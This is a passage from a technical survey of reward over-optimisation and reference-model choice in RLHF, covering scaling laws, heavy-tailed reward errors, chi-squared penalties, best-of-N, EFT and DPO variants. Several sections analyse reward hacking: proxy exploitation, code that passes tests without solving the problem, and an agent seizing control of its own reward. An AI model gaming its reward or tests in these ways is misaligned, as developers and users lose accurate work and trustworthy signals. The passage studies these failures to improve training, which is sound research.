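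Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging the scores of n reward models reduces the loss at a rate of 1/√n. The proof requires bounded rewards and models whose errors average out to zero. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share biases, such as the preference for longer summaries that Stiennon and colleagues found, and averaging does not remove these.

### Measuring over-optimisation

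The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

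With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)
- PPO: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Under the PPO formula, the gold reward returns to its starting value at 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats.

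Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both models, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

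PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide for the other. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the KL without raising the proxy or gold reward.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not improve the gold reward. The penalty limited over-optimisation only by keeping the model from moving as far, as stopping training early also did. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of why RLHF includes the penalty. The paper's other experiments therefore set it to zero. The paper warns that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also already limits how far each update can move the model from its recent versions.

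Only some kinds of error in the proxy make the gold reward fall. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed over the reference's responses. Optimising the proxy then never lowers the true reward, which rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain, equal to the true reward's share of the total variance. If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where proxy and gold scores are less closely related. D is an example, because it is rare under the reference and its error is large.

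The experiment can't detect cases where people's labels differ from what they want, because the gold model defines what counts as a good response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. The PPO formula fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

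### How much divergence the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should allow more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much more in a simple model where the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. A developer therefore can't do better than to find the best of those 2M, whose expected advantage is roughly s·√(2·log 2M). The KL divergence K imposes its own limit of s·√(2K). Together these give:

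gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. A tenfold increase in data raises the second limit on K by only 2.3 nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, found the value of N at which the gold reward peaked. The peak rose in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy could not distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held, with a somewhat looser fit, when the team flipped about a third of the labels according to the Bradley–Terry model.

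The evidence for the advice that K should grow with log M is weaker. N stopped at 8,192, which is about 8 nats of KL, while log M passes 8 at around 3,000 comparisons. If p were close to 1, the peaks should have levelled off at around 3,000 comparisons, but they kept rising up to 300,000. Either p is small in practice or the simple model's constants are wrong. The experiment therefore supports diminishing returns from data, but doesn't give developers a way to convert a number of comparisons into a KL limit. It also covered only best-of-N and reweighted samples, not trained models.

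### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small KL divergence from the reference model can completely fail to limit the effect of errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose the reference produces, with probability 1/t², a response whose proxy reward is too high by more than t. A tuned model could produce such responses with probability 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about 10, since each such response adds more than t and they appear 10/t of the time. The KL divergence from the reference is roughly (10/t)·log(10t) nats, which is 0.08 at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. The proxy reward can therefore rise by any amount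 while the KL divergence stays close to zero. The true reward hardly changes, because the model behaves like the reference almost all the time.

If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t) instead, the same change at t = 1,000 requires a KL divergence of 9.9 nats from the reference model. The KL divergence needed to make a rare response more likely then grows at the same rate as the response's reward.

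The formula for the target distribution also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the normaliser Z is then infinite at every β and the objective has no best solution. A real model can produce only finitely many responses within its length limit, so Z is finite, but rewards can still be extreme enough to cause the problem in practice.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the target's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. They find the same division between light and heavy tails when a developer keeps only responses above a reward threshold, so replacing the KL penalty with a strict filter would not solve the problem of heavy-tailed error.

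Their tests on two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. When they used Starling-7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the rewards were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A model that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model but gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so this was a very poor way to exploit the reward model.

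These tests can't rule out the problem. A sample of 16,000 contains few responses as rare as one in 10,000 and probably none as rare as one in a million. The tests also measured the reward, not its error, so the tail of the error can only be inferred. On random token sequences, Starling's results were ambiguous. The reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is probably untrue.

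However, the theorem about heavy tails proves only that harmful models exist at low KL. Training may not find them, because responses that are never sampled don't affect it. Capping the reward removes the problem as Kwa and colleagues define it, but doesn't make the reward correct. For example, D's reward is only 3, but D still gets most of the probability at β = 0.1.

### When the reference rules out too little

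The KL penalty also depends on the reference giving low probability to bad behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model trained to imitate trustworthy people may not do this in unfamiliar situations. Even if those people would never take some action, a model with no examples of them in that situation gives the action some probability, because its training data don't rule it out.

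Suppose people never take a certain action, and a reference model that imitates them gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the reference is only 0.01 nats, so the reference is a good imitator by the usual measure. A tuned model that copies the reference exactly incurs no KL penalty, yet its divergence from the people's behaviour is infinite. Staying close to the reference therefore doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

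Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could describe the people's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it observes more. For each program, the proof constructs a variant that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs, then pursues the reward as effectively as possible. If the change adds L bits to the program, the variant starts with at least 2^(−L) times the original's weight. Until the event occurs, both programs make the same predictions, so no observation can lower the variant's weight relative to the original's.

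The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least 2^(−L) of its probability, so a tuned model can adopt that behaviour with a total KL divergence of at most L·log 2, however long the behaviour lasts. If L is 1,000 bits, this limit is 693 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats on each 24-token continuation, and at that rate a model would reach 693 nats in about 70 continuations. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

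Several assumptions separate this result from ordinary RLHF. Language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and no practical system can consider every program. The theorem also applies one KL limit to an agent's whole lifetime, whereas RLHF usually penalises each response separately and often scores only short ones. Finally, the argument assumes that the tuned model is capable enough to find the reward-seeking behaviour and that this behaviour is harmful. The last assumption is plausible for an agent that could take control of its own reward, but not for a summariser.

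The team looked for evidence of the mechanism by training a model with reinforcement learning while penalising its divergence from the pre-trained model Mixtral-8x7B. They report that Mixtral seldom gave simple behaviours very low probability and that the tuned model exploited this, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the claim that a reference model can leave simple behaviours too probable, but it does not show that the behaviours with the highest reward are simple, which the theoretical argument also needs.

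Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference, an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain instead of spreading its probability over everything it can't exclude. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version, like the Bayesian one, is impossible to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test.

### A penalty that resists rare errors

Another response is to keep the reference and change the measure of distance. Aminian and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Huang and colleagues to use the chi-squared divergence:

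χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

This averages the ratio between the two models' probabilities instead of its log, so it penalises large increases much more than the KL divergence does. If the developer subtracts (β/2)·χ² from the average reward, the exact solution is:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now rises in proportion to how far its reward exceeds c, rather than exponentially. In the example with D, the solution at β = 0.1 gives C a probability of 0.98 and D a probability of 0.02, for an average true reward of 1.96. With the KL penalty, the highest average at any β is 1.60. The chi-squared solution also fails when β is small enough, and at β = 0.001 it always produces D.

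This penalty also works against heavy-tailed errors, provided their variance under the reference is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to any other model can raise the average error by at most the square root of the product of χ² and that variance. A developer who has checked the reward model on ordinary samples from the reference therefore has some protection when the model moves away from it. The KL divergence gives no such guarantee, as the example with errors above t shows.

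But the chi-squared penalty suppresses rare good responses as strongly as rare errors. Suppose people want a response that the reference gives once in a billion samples and a tuned model gives half the time. The KL divergence is about 9.7 nats, which is within the range developers have used, but the chi-squared divergence is about 250 million. Chi-squared regularisation suits a reference that already produces good responses reasonably often.

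### Cautious sampling and tuning against true rewards

Best-of-N is partly protected against reward errors, because it uses only the order of the rewards and can't make D more than N times as likely as it is under the reference. When the example includes D, best-of-N's average true reward is 1.63 at N = 10 and 1.91 at N = 40, well above the best result with the KL penalty. It then falls to 0.74 at N = 1,000 and almost to 0 at N = 10,000. Aminian and colleagues cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that best-of-N over-optimises in this way when N is large and the reward error is fixed.

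Soft best-of-N, which picks among the N responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β), makes a large N safer. At N = 1,000 and β = 0.5, the average true reward in the example is about 1.5, twice that of ordinary best-of-N. At N = 40, soft best-of-N would lower the true reward, because ordinary best-of-N rarely draws D and usually returns C. Aminian and colleagues find, in theory and in experiments, that soft best-of-N helps most when the proxy is poor.

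Their analysis also explains why an ordinary accuracy test can miss the danger. They measure the reward error by a quantity that, in the notation used here, is:

β · log E_ref[exp(error²/β)]

E_ref is the average over the reference's responses. When β is large, the expression is the mean squared error, which is only 0.009 in the example because D is rare. It rises to 2.2 at β = 1 and 8.3 at β = 0.1, and approaches 9, the square of D's error, as β goes to zero. A smaller β therefore gives the worst error more weight relative to the average error.

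If a developer can obtain some true rewards, for instance from careful human judgements, they can search directly for the N or β at which true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues proposed a hedging method for this in 2025, called HedgeTune. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' covariance formula offers another way to choose β, because it still gives the gain in true reward when the r in exp(r/β)/Z is the proxy reward. The developer can therefore estimate the whole curve of true reward against β from one set of reference responses scored with both rewards.

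The estimate can be wrong if the sample misses rare errors. A set of 1,000 responses to the prompt in the example would miss D 37% of the time, and the true reward would then appear to keep rising as β fell. Large samples are difficult to obtain because true rewards are expensive, so a developer who finds no peak should not conclude that β can be reduced indefinitely.

### Updating or resetting the reference

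Many developers want the tuned model to move far from where it started. A fixed reference then gets in the way, and one solution is to replace it with the current model from time to time. The formula for the target distribution gives the effect. Suppose training reaches the target for a penalty β, and the developer makes that model the new reference and trains again on the same reward:

π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(r/(β/2)), before rescaling

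Running k rounds at β and resetting the reference after each one is equivalent to running one round at β/k. Four rounds at β = 1 therefore lead to the target for β = 0.25, where D has a probability of 34%. Resetting the reference makes good but rare responses easier to find. C has a probability of 10% under the original reference and 34% after one round, so the model samples it more often in the next round. But every reset weakens the protection against reward errors.

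Collecting new comparisons at each reset changes this. The new reward model can correct mistakes like D because people have judged the current model's responses. Gao and colleagues estimate from their PPO formula that splitting a given distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add b·d·log k to the gold reward. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that the constants stay the same between rounds and that the distances add up.

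He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, take a more gradual approach. PPO limits movement from the original reference with the KL penalty and movement from the current model by clipping its updates. As the two models separate, fewer and fewer distributions are close to both. He and colleagues replace the two limits with a weighted sum of KL penalties, giving weight α to the original reference π₀ and 1 − α to the current model π_t. They prove that this is the same as a single penalty towards a mixture of the two:

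π_mix(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α)

The mixture moves as the model improves, much like the reference in a 2024 method by Gorbatovski and colleagues that He and colleagues cite, which also updates the reference during training. Unlike repeated resets, the mixture always keeps some connection to the original. With a fixed reward and exact training at each round, the process settles at the distribution that leaves π_t unchanged:

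π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/(αβ))

This is the ordinary target distribution with a penalty of αβ. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, settings from some of the team's tests, it would be 0.005. Part of the method's advantage may therefore come from a much weaker effective penalty, which it approaches in small, stable steps. (Their full algorithm also rescales rewards within each batch, so the equivalence is only approximate.)

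The DAR algorithm repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own responses, giving more weight to those with high rewards and those more likely under the original reference. In tests with Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4-Turbo preferred DAR's responses to the reference's 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of the lead over GRPO came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% of comparisons with the reference and GRPO won 83.0%. On harmlessness, DAR and GRPO were practically equal.

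He and colleagues also report that DAR achieves more reward for a given KL divergence, but they measured its divergence from the moving mixture rather than the original reference. The mixture is closer to the tuned model, so this comparison favours DAR. The win rates aren't affected.

The same experiments directly tested removing the original reference. As the team lowered α, performance improved and responses became longer. At α = 0, with only the penalty towards the current model left, responses became unnecessarily long and 8% of them lacked the token that marks the end. A small weight on the original reference prevented this, even though a weight of 0.1 lets the model move far from it.

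### Training without the reference

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code with tests. There is no learned reward to exploit, and a model learning to reason may need to produce text very unlike the reference's. A paper by He and colleagues cites DAPO, a 2025 method by Yu and colleagues, as an example of training on verifiable rewards with no reference term. The paper concludes that developers should decide whether to use the penalty based on the task.

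When a checker can accept wrong answers, even a small KL penalty has an advantage over none. Suppose the reference model solves a programming problem in 16% of samples and, in another 0.1%, writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the target distribution keeps these two kinds of response at their original odds of 160 to 1, so the faulty code makes up at most about 0.6% of its responses for any β above zero. If β is zero, a model that always writes the faulty code scores the same as one that always solves the problem, and which one training produces depends on which responses it happens to reinforce.

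## Choosing the reference model for sampling

Sampling needs a reference model even when training doesn't, because the program has to draw its responses from some distribution. The reward only changes the odds between responses that the reference already produces, so if the reference is poorly chosen, the best response can stay almost as rare as it was before the reward was applied.

### Two roles for the reference

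Emulated fine-tuning (EFT) uses a reference model in two places. Writing π_base for the model to be reweighted, the formula is:

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · π_ft(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The reference in the denominator, π_ref, defines the implicit reward. It must be the model that developers fine-tuned to get π_ft, because dividing by any other model changes the reward, as when the wrong reference reversed the ranking of A and C. The developer can choose any model as π_base, the reference for sampling. For any choice, the formula gives the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective that uses this reward and measures the penalty from π_base.

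In ordinary RLHF, one model fills both roles. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* separates them by using pre-trained models of different sizes. π_base in its formula could also be a supervised or aligned model.

The log-ratio still has to suit the large model it is added to. Many chat models go through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. The log-ratio between a small chat model and its pre-trained version reflects both stages, while the log-ratio between the chat model and its supervised version reflects only preference training. A developer could add either log-ratio to any of three kinds of large model.

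| Large model to be reweighted | Small chat ÷ small pre-trained | Small chat ÷ small supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Each stage counts once | Only the preferences count |
| Supervised | The supervised stage counts twice | Each stage counts once |
| Chat | Both stages count twice | The preferences count twice |

To count each stage once, the large model has to be at the same stage of training as the small model in the denominator.

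### Counting the preferences twice

In the running example, if a developer double counts by reweighting the tuned model for β = 1 by its own implicit reward, A, B and C get probabilities of 0.072, 0.268 and 0.660. This is the target distribution for β = 0.5, so the developer has halved β without meaning to.

A developer can legitimately do this to strengthen the reward, as DeRa does at λ = 2. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same kind of blending to image generators to try different penalty strengths with little compute. A developer who does this by accident also strengthens the reward's mistakes. In the earlier example, it would make the overrated response D about five times as common.

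When the aligned model and the small pair come from different projects, their rewards add, each divided by its own β. The preferences count twice only to the extent that the two rewards measure the same thing. A chat model aligned for general helpfulness could serve as π_base for a small pair tuned on legal drafting. If the small pair is another general-purpose chat model and its predecessor, most of its reward is probably already in the large model.

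### When the reference hardly ever gives the best response

Now suppose the reference gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.399 and C only 0.001, with the same rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the weights are 0.6, 1.085 and 0.007. Although C has the highest reward, the target gives it a probability of only 0.4%, about four times its reference probability, while B gets 64%.

As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes, KL-regularised alignment can't add responses that the base model rules out. C is only rare, so a smaller β can still make it likely. C reaches a probability of one half at β = 0.68 with the original reference, but only at β = 0.17 with the new one. At β = 0.17, an error of 1 in the reward multiplies a response's odds by about 400, compared with 4.4 at β = 0.68. With poor coverage, the developer therefore has to rely much more on the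 reward being accurate.

How much this matters depends on the sampler. Best-of-N can choose C only if it draws C, and 100 draws from the new reference include C less than 10% of the time. EFT can raise a rare token's probability during decoding, which is how proxy-tuning got a model to use an unfamiliar answer format almost every time. This works only if tuning the small model raised the probabilities of the right tokens.

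### What the reward leaves in place

The target distribution keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses, so traits that the reward doesn't score come from the reference. If a small model were fine-tuned only to solve arithmetic problems, adding the log-ratio of its tuned and untuned versions to a pre-trained model's log-probabilities would give no reason to expect the result to refuse dangerous requests. Using an aligned model as the reference would carry over its refusals, along with its developer's other priorities.

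Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, measured some of these priorities by comparing Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning and alignment. Each of 20 business scenarios offered two defensible options, one of which matched typical alignment goals such as safety or honesty. In one scenario, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can halt production or continue while monitoring the contamination. Park sampled 50 answers to a neutral version of each scenario and 50 to each of three versions that added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis.

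| | Pre-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where the model favoured the aligned option | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Its average probability in those scenarios | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Cases where pressure reversed the majority answer | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |

Part of the difference in reversals arises because the pre-trained model's probabilities are close to even, so a small difference in reward can turn a 58% majority into a minority. The figures are still useful for judging a reference. At β = 1, lowering an option's probability from 0.58 to 0.5 requires the alternative's reward to be 0.32 higher, while lowering it from 0.92 to 0.5 requires it to be 2.44 higher.

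Alignment also changed which group the model ranked first. In eight further scenarios, the models ranked five groups with competing requests. The pre-trained model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 28% and 42%. Neither model is neutral, so switching to a pre-trained reference replaces one set of defaults with another.

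### Comparing the candidates

The table compares five candidates for π_base. A tempered reference is an existing model whose probabilities the developer has made more even ("heated") or more concentrated ("cooled").

| Reference | Coverage | Traits left in place | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Broad, but direct answers to requests may be rare | Habits of internet text | None for training, but many draws if the sampler selects whole responses |
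| Supervised | Good for responses like the demonstrations | The demonstrators' style and mistakes | Demonstrations and a round of training |
| Already aligned | Good for approved responses, poor for those that training suppressed | The developer's priorities and refusals | None if the developer has released it |
| Larger | Usually better, especially for facts | More knowledge, with its own habits | A pass of the large model for every token |
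| Tempered | Wider when heated, narrower when cooled | The same traits, weaker or stronger | No extra model |

For EFT, the reference model must also use the same tokeniser as the small pair. Tempering never changes the tokeniser, and supervised or aligned versions of a model usually keep it, so this requirement mainly restricts the choice of a larger model.

A supervised fine-tuned model is often the easiest reference to use with best-of-N, because a fair share of its responses already answer the question. For EFT, when the only small models available are a chat model and its pre-trained version, a large pre-trained model is the natural reference because this applies each fine-tuning stage only once.

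### Whether a small model's reward transfers

Using a larger π_base assumes that the small pair ranks responses correctly even when only the large model would write them. Suppose the large reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a fourth response, E, a probability of 0.1. If E is an expert answer that neither small model would produce and it deserves a reward of 3, the target at β = 1 gives it a probability of 34%. But if the small pair scores E no higher than A, E gets at most 2.5%. The small pair could also overrate E. If E is a convincing falsehood that deserves a reward of 0 and the small pair gives it 3, E appears 34% of the time instead of 2.5%.

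EFT's up-scaling results offer indirect support, since both factuality and helpfulness improved in all six tests. But these tests measured the quality of the final text, which a larger reference could improve even if the small model's reward ranked expert answers incorrectly. In the example of Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, the reward only had to favour cities over years, and the large model supplied the right city. Transfer is harder when the reward has to judge content that the small model doesn't understand, which could partly explain why up-scaling recovered much less of the gain in helpfulness than in factuality.

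The earlier tests of implicit rewards are more directly relevant to ranking, because the rewards were less accurate on unfamiliar datasets and on paraphrases. A larger model's outputs are likely to differ from a small one's in both subject matter and wording.

Other methods depend on the same assumption. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) guides a larger model by using the log-ratio of two small models to rank the larger model's candidate text. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) samples text with a high implicit reward and uses it to train a stronger model. It aims to reduce noise from the weak models but warns that the strong model can still inherit their biases. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming random noise. It uses the log-ratio to correct each step of the transformation, so the reward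 can be transferred to a larger model without training or search.

A developer can test the assumption before relying on it. People compare pairs of responses from the large model, and the developer counts how often the log-ratio of the two small models favours the response they preferred. With 400 comparisons and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points.

### Tempering the reference

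Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, let the developer vary the influence of the reference as well as that of the reward. In the notation used here, they add β(α − 1) · log π_ref(y|x) to the reward. The penalty stays the same, and the exact solution becomes:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^α · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The exponent α acts as one divided by the temperature. Values above 1 lower the temperature and favour the reference's most likely responses. Values between 0 and 1 raise it, and α = 0 removes the reference's influence. A negative α favours responses that are unlikely under the reference. The table gives the results at β = 1. The final column is for the reference that gives C a probability of 0.001.

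| α | A | B | C | C, if its reference probability is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.361 | 0.109 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.324 | 0.508 | 8.6% |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 66.5% |

Heating the reference model raises the probability of C without a smaller β, so it doesn't amplify errors in the reward. In a real language model, though, it would also raise the probability of a vast number of meaningless strings. Preference matching, which corresponds to the last row, had this problem.

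The formula applies α to the probability of the whole response. Dividing each token's logits by a temperature only approximates this, because it renormalises the probabilities at every token. Wang and colleagues instead draw N responses from the ordinary reference model, add the extra term to each response's reward, and select one by soft best-of-N. This approaches the tempered target as N grows, but with a moderate N the sample may miss rare responses, which then can't be selected. To improve coverage, the developer also has to generate the candidates at a higher temperature and correct for the change in sampling probabilities.

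They tested tempering on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images, answered 63.4% correctly when they sampled its answers and 66.1% when they always took the most likely answer, which corresponds to an infinite α. They then added an artificial reward with an error rate they controlled, chose α and the weight of the reward on 200 questions, and tested those settings on the other 4,041.

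The best α was close to zero when the reward was accurate, since following the reward was enough, and larger when the reward was mediocre, which gave the reference more influence. As the reward became unreliable, accuracy fell towards that of the reference alone instead of collapsing. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, which is roughly chance on these questions, its best weight was negative because its choices were evidence of which answers were wrong.

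### Pooling several models

The same paper extends the formula to any number of models by raising each model's probability to its own weight, multiplying the results and rescaling the product. A reward model can be included as a factor of exp(r). EFT is a special case in which the large reference and the small tuned model have weights of 1 and the small reference has a weight of −1.

Pooling helps most when the models make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues show this for questions with two possible answers, where each model's log-odds for the right answer follow a normal distribution. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, one model picks the right answer 69% of the time. Pooling four independent models raises this to 84%, but pooling four with a correlation of 0.5 raises it to only 74%, and adding more models with that correlation can't raise it above 76%. Pooling several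 versions of one model may therefore help little.

The main test used grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and four small models: Gemma-3-1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini. One model, the reference, wrote up to 200 solutions to each problem, and all four scored every solution by its average log-probability per token. Because the models scored finished text, they didn't need a common tokeniser. The team chose the four weights by maximising accuracy on 200 problems and tested them on the other 1,119.

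| Reference | One solution | Pooled scores, sampled | Pooled scores, highest | Best simple best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

The figures are averages over sample sizes from 20 to 200. The last column uses whichever did best of the four individual scores and their plain sum.

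Pooling raised Gemma's accuracy by more than 16 percentage points, but most of that gain was available without tuning any weights. With Gemma as the reference, the tuned weights were −0.038 for Gemma, 2.55 for Qwen2, 10.2 for Qwen3 and 33.9 for Phi, so pooling mostly amounted to using Phi to score Gemma's solutions. The resulting accuracy was still more than 21 percentage points below that of a single solution from Phi. A developer who can run Phi to score 200 solutions can instead use it to write one, with much less compute.

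The main obstacle was probably that log-probabilities are an imperfect guide to correctness, since a fluent solution with an arithmetic error can still have a high log-probability. Coverage was probably less of a problem, because even if Gemma solves a problem only 2% of the time, 200 attempts will include at least one correct solution 98% of the time.

The weights of around 34 look extreme because they apply to per-token averages. For a 150-token solution, a weight of 33.9 on the average has the same effect as 0.23 on the total. Because of the averaging, the experiment also doesn't follow the theory exactly. The selection rule subtracts the reference's score to correct for sampling the solutions from the reference, but subtracting a per-token average removes only a small part of the reference's influence.

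The team ran all the experiments on one desktop computer with a single graphics card and describes them as a proof of concept. Both tasks had checkable answers, which supplied the true rewards used to choose the weights. For open-ended requests, a developer would need careful human judgements instead.

### Stronger references in DPO

Developers can also compare reference models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), by changing the reference term in its loss while keeping the same preference comparisons. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examines this choice of reference. Yuan and colleagues cite it among the evidence that a stronger or better-matched reference makes training more stable and the final model better, sometimes better than a model trained without a reference.

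The match between the reference and the initial policy probably matters. DPO usually starts from a copy of its reference. If the reference differs from the initial policy, some preference pairs begin with a large gap in implicit reward that did not come from preference data. The loss then gives those pairs too much or too little weight.

Yuan and colleagues also propose a fix for premature satisfaction, in which DPO reduces its updates too early because the reference is "pessimistic", meaning it makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. Their modified loss, HyPO, treats a pessimistic reference as neutral by replacing the reference's log-odds for the preferred response with zero whenever they are negative.

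In the running example, the reference is pessimistic when a person prefers C to A. At β = 1, DPO's loss on this pair is lowest when C is 1.23 times as likely as A. This ratio rises to about 6.6 with HyPO, and to 7.39, the preference odds, with no reference. HyPO thus gives up most of the protection that the reference offers on such pairs. If the label is wrong, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the mistake than DPO does, as HyPO's developers acknowledge.

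DPO and HyPO both started from the same supervised version of Llama-3-8B and used the same settings and preference comparisons. The model trained with HyPO made the preferred response more likely in 60.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. HyPO's responses also beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons.

HyPO had two further advantages in the main results: an extra margin in the loss and a better reference model, which had the same architecture and had already been aligned. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge where the benchmark requires one.

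 AlpacaEval 2.0 does not, so a single model, GPT-4-Preview-1106, is both the opponent and the judge.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO (no reference) | TR-DPO (updated reference) | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

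On the two Llama models, HyPO's win rates (with and without the length correction) were 8.9 points above DPO's on average. Going back to the ordinary reference lowered HyPO's average by 4.1 points, and also removing the extra margin brought the total drop to 4.2. The better reference therefore accounts for nearly half of the lead. The comparison doesn't include plain DPO with the better reference, so we can't tell how much DPO would gain from that change alone.

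The better reference had also been trained on preferences. Training against it, like sampling from it, adds a second round of preferences to the first, so some of its benefit may come from a stronger effective reward.

### Aligning before distilling

Cha and Cho study reference models with poor coverage. Developers often distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate its samples, then align the smaller model using its distilled version as the reference. Distillation tends to drop rare behaviour, so Cha and Cho recommend aligning the larger model first and distilling it afterwards.

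Their controlled experiment replaces text with points on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, and the reward is highest at the centre of one of them. A model with six clusters represents the large reference model, and distilling it gives a model with three or four clusters. Before any alignment, the six-cluster model produced more than twice as many points near the maximum reward as the three-cluster model.

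They then compared the two orders of training with PPO, GRPO and DPO, using 20 random seeds for each setting. Aligning first gave higher rewards, more points near the target and less variation between seeds in nearly all settings. Longer training did not make up for distilling first. With a strong penalty, the models distilled first sometimes covered more of the true distribution, but they did so by spreading their probability widely and did not recover the target.

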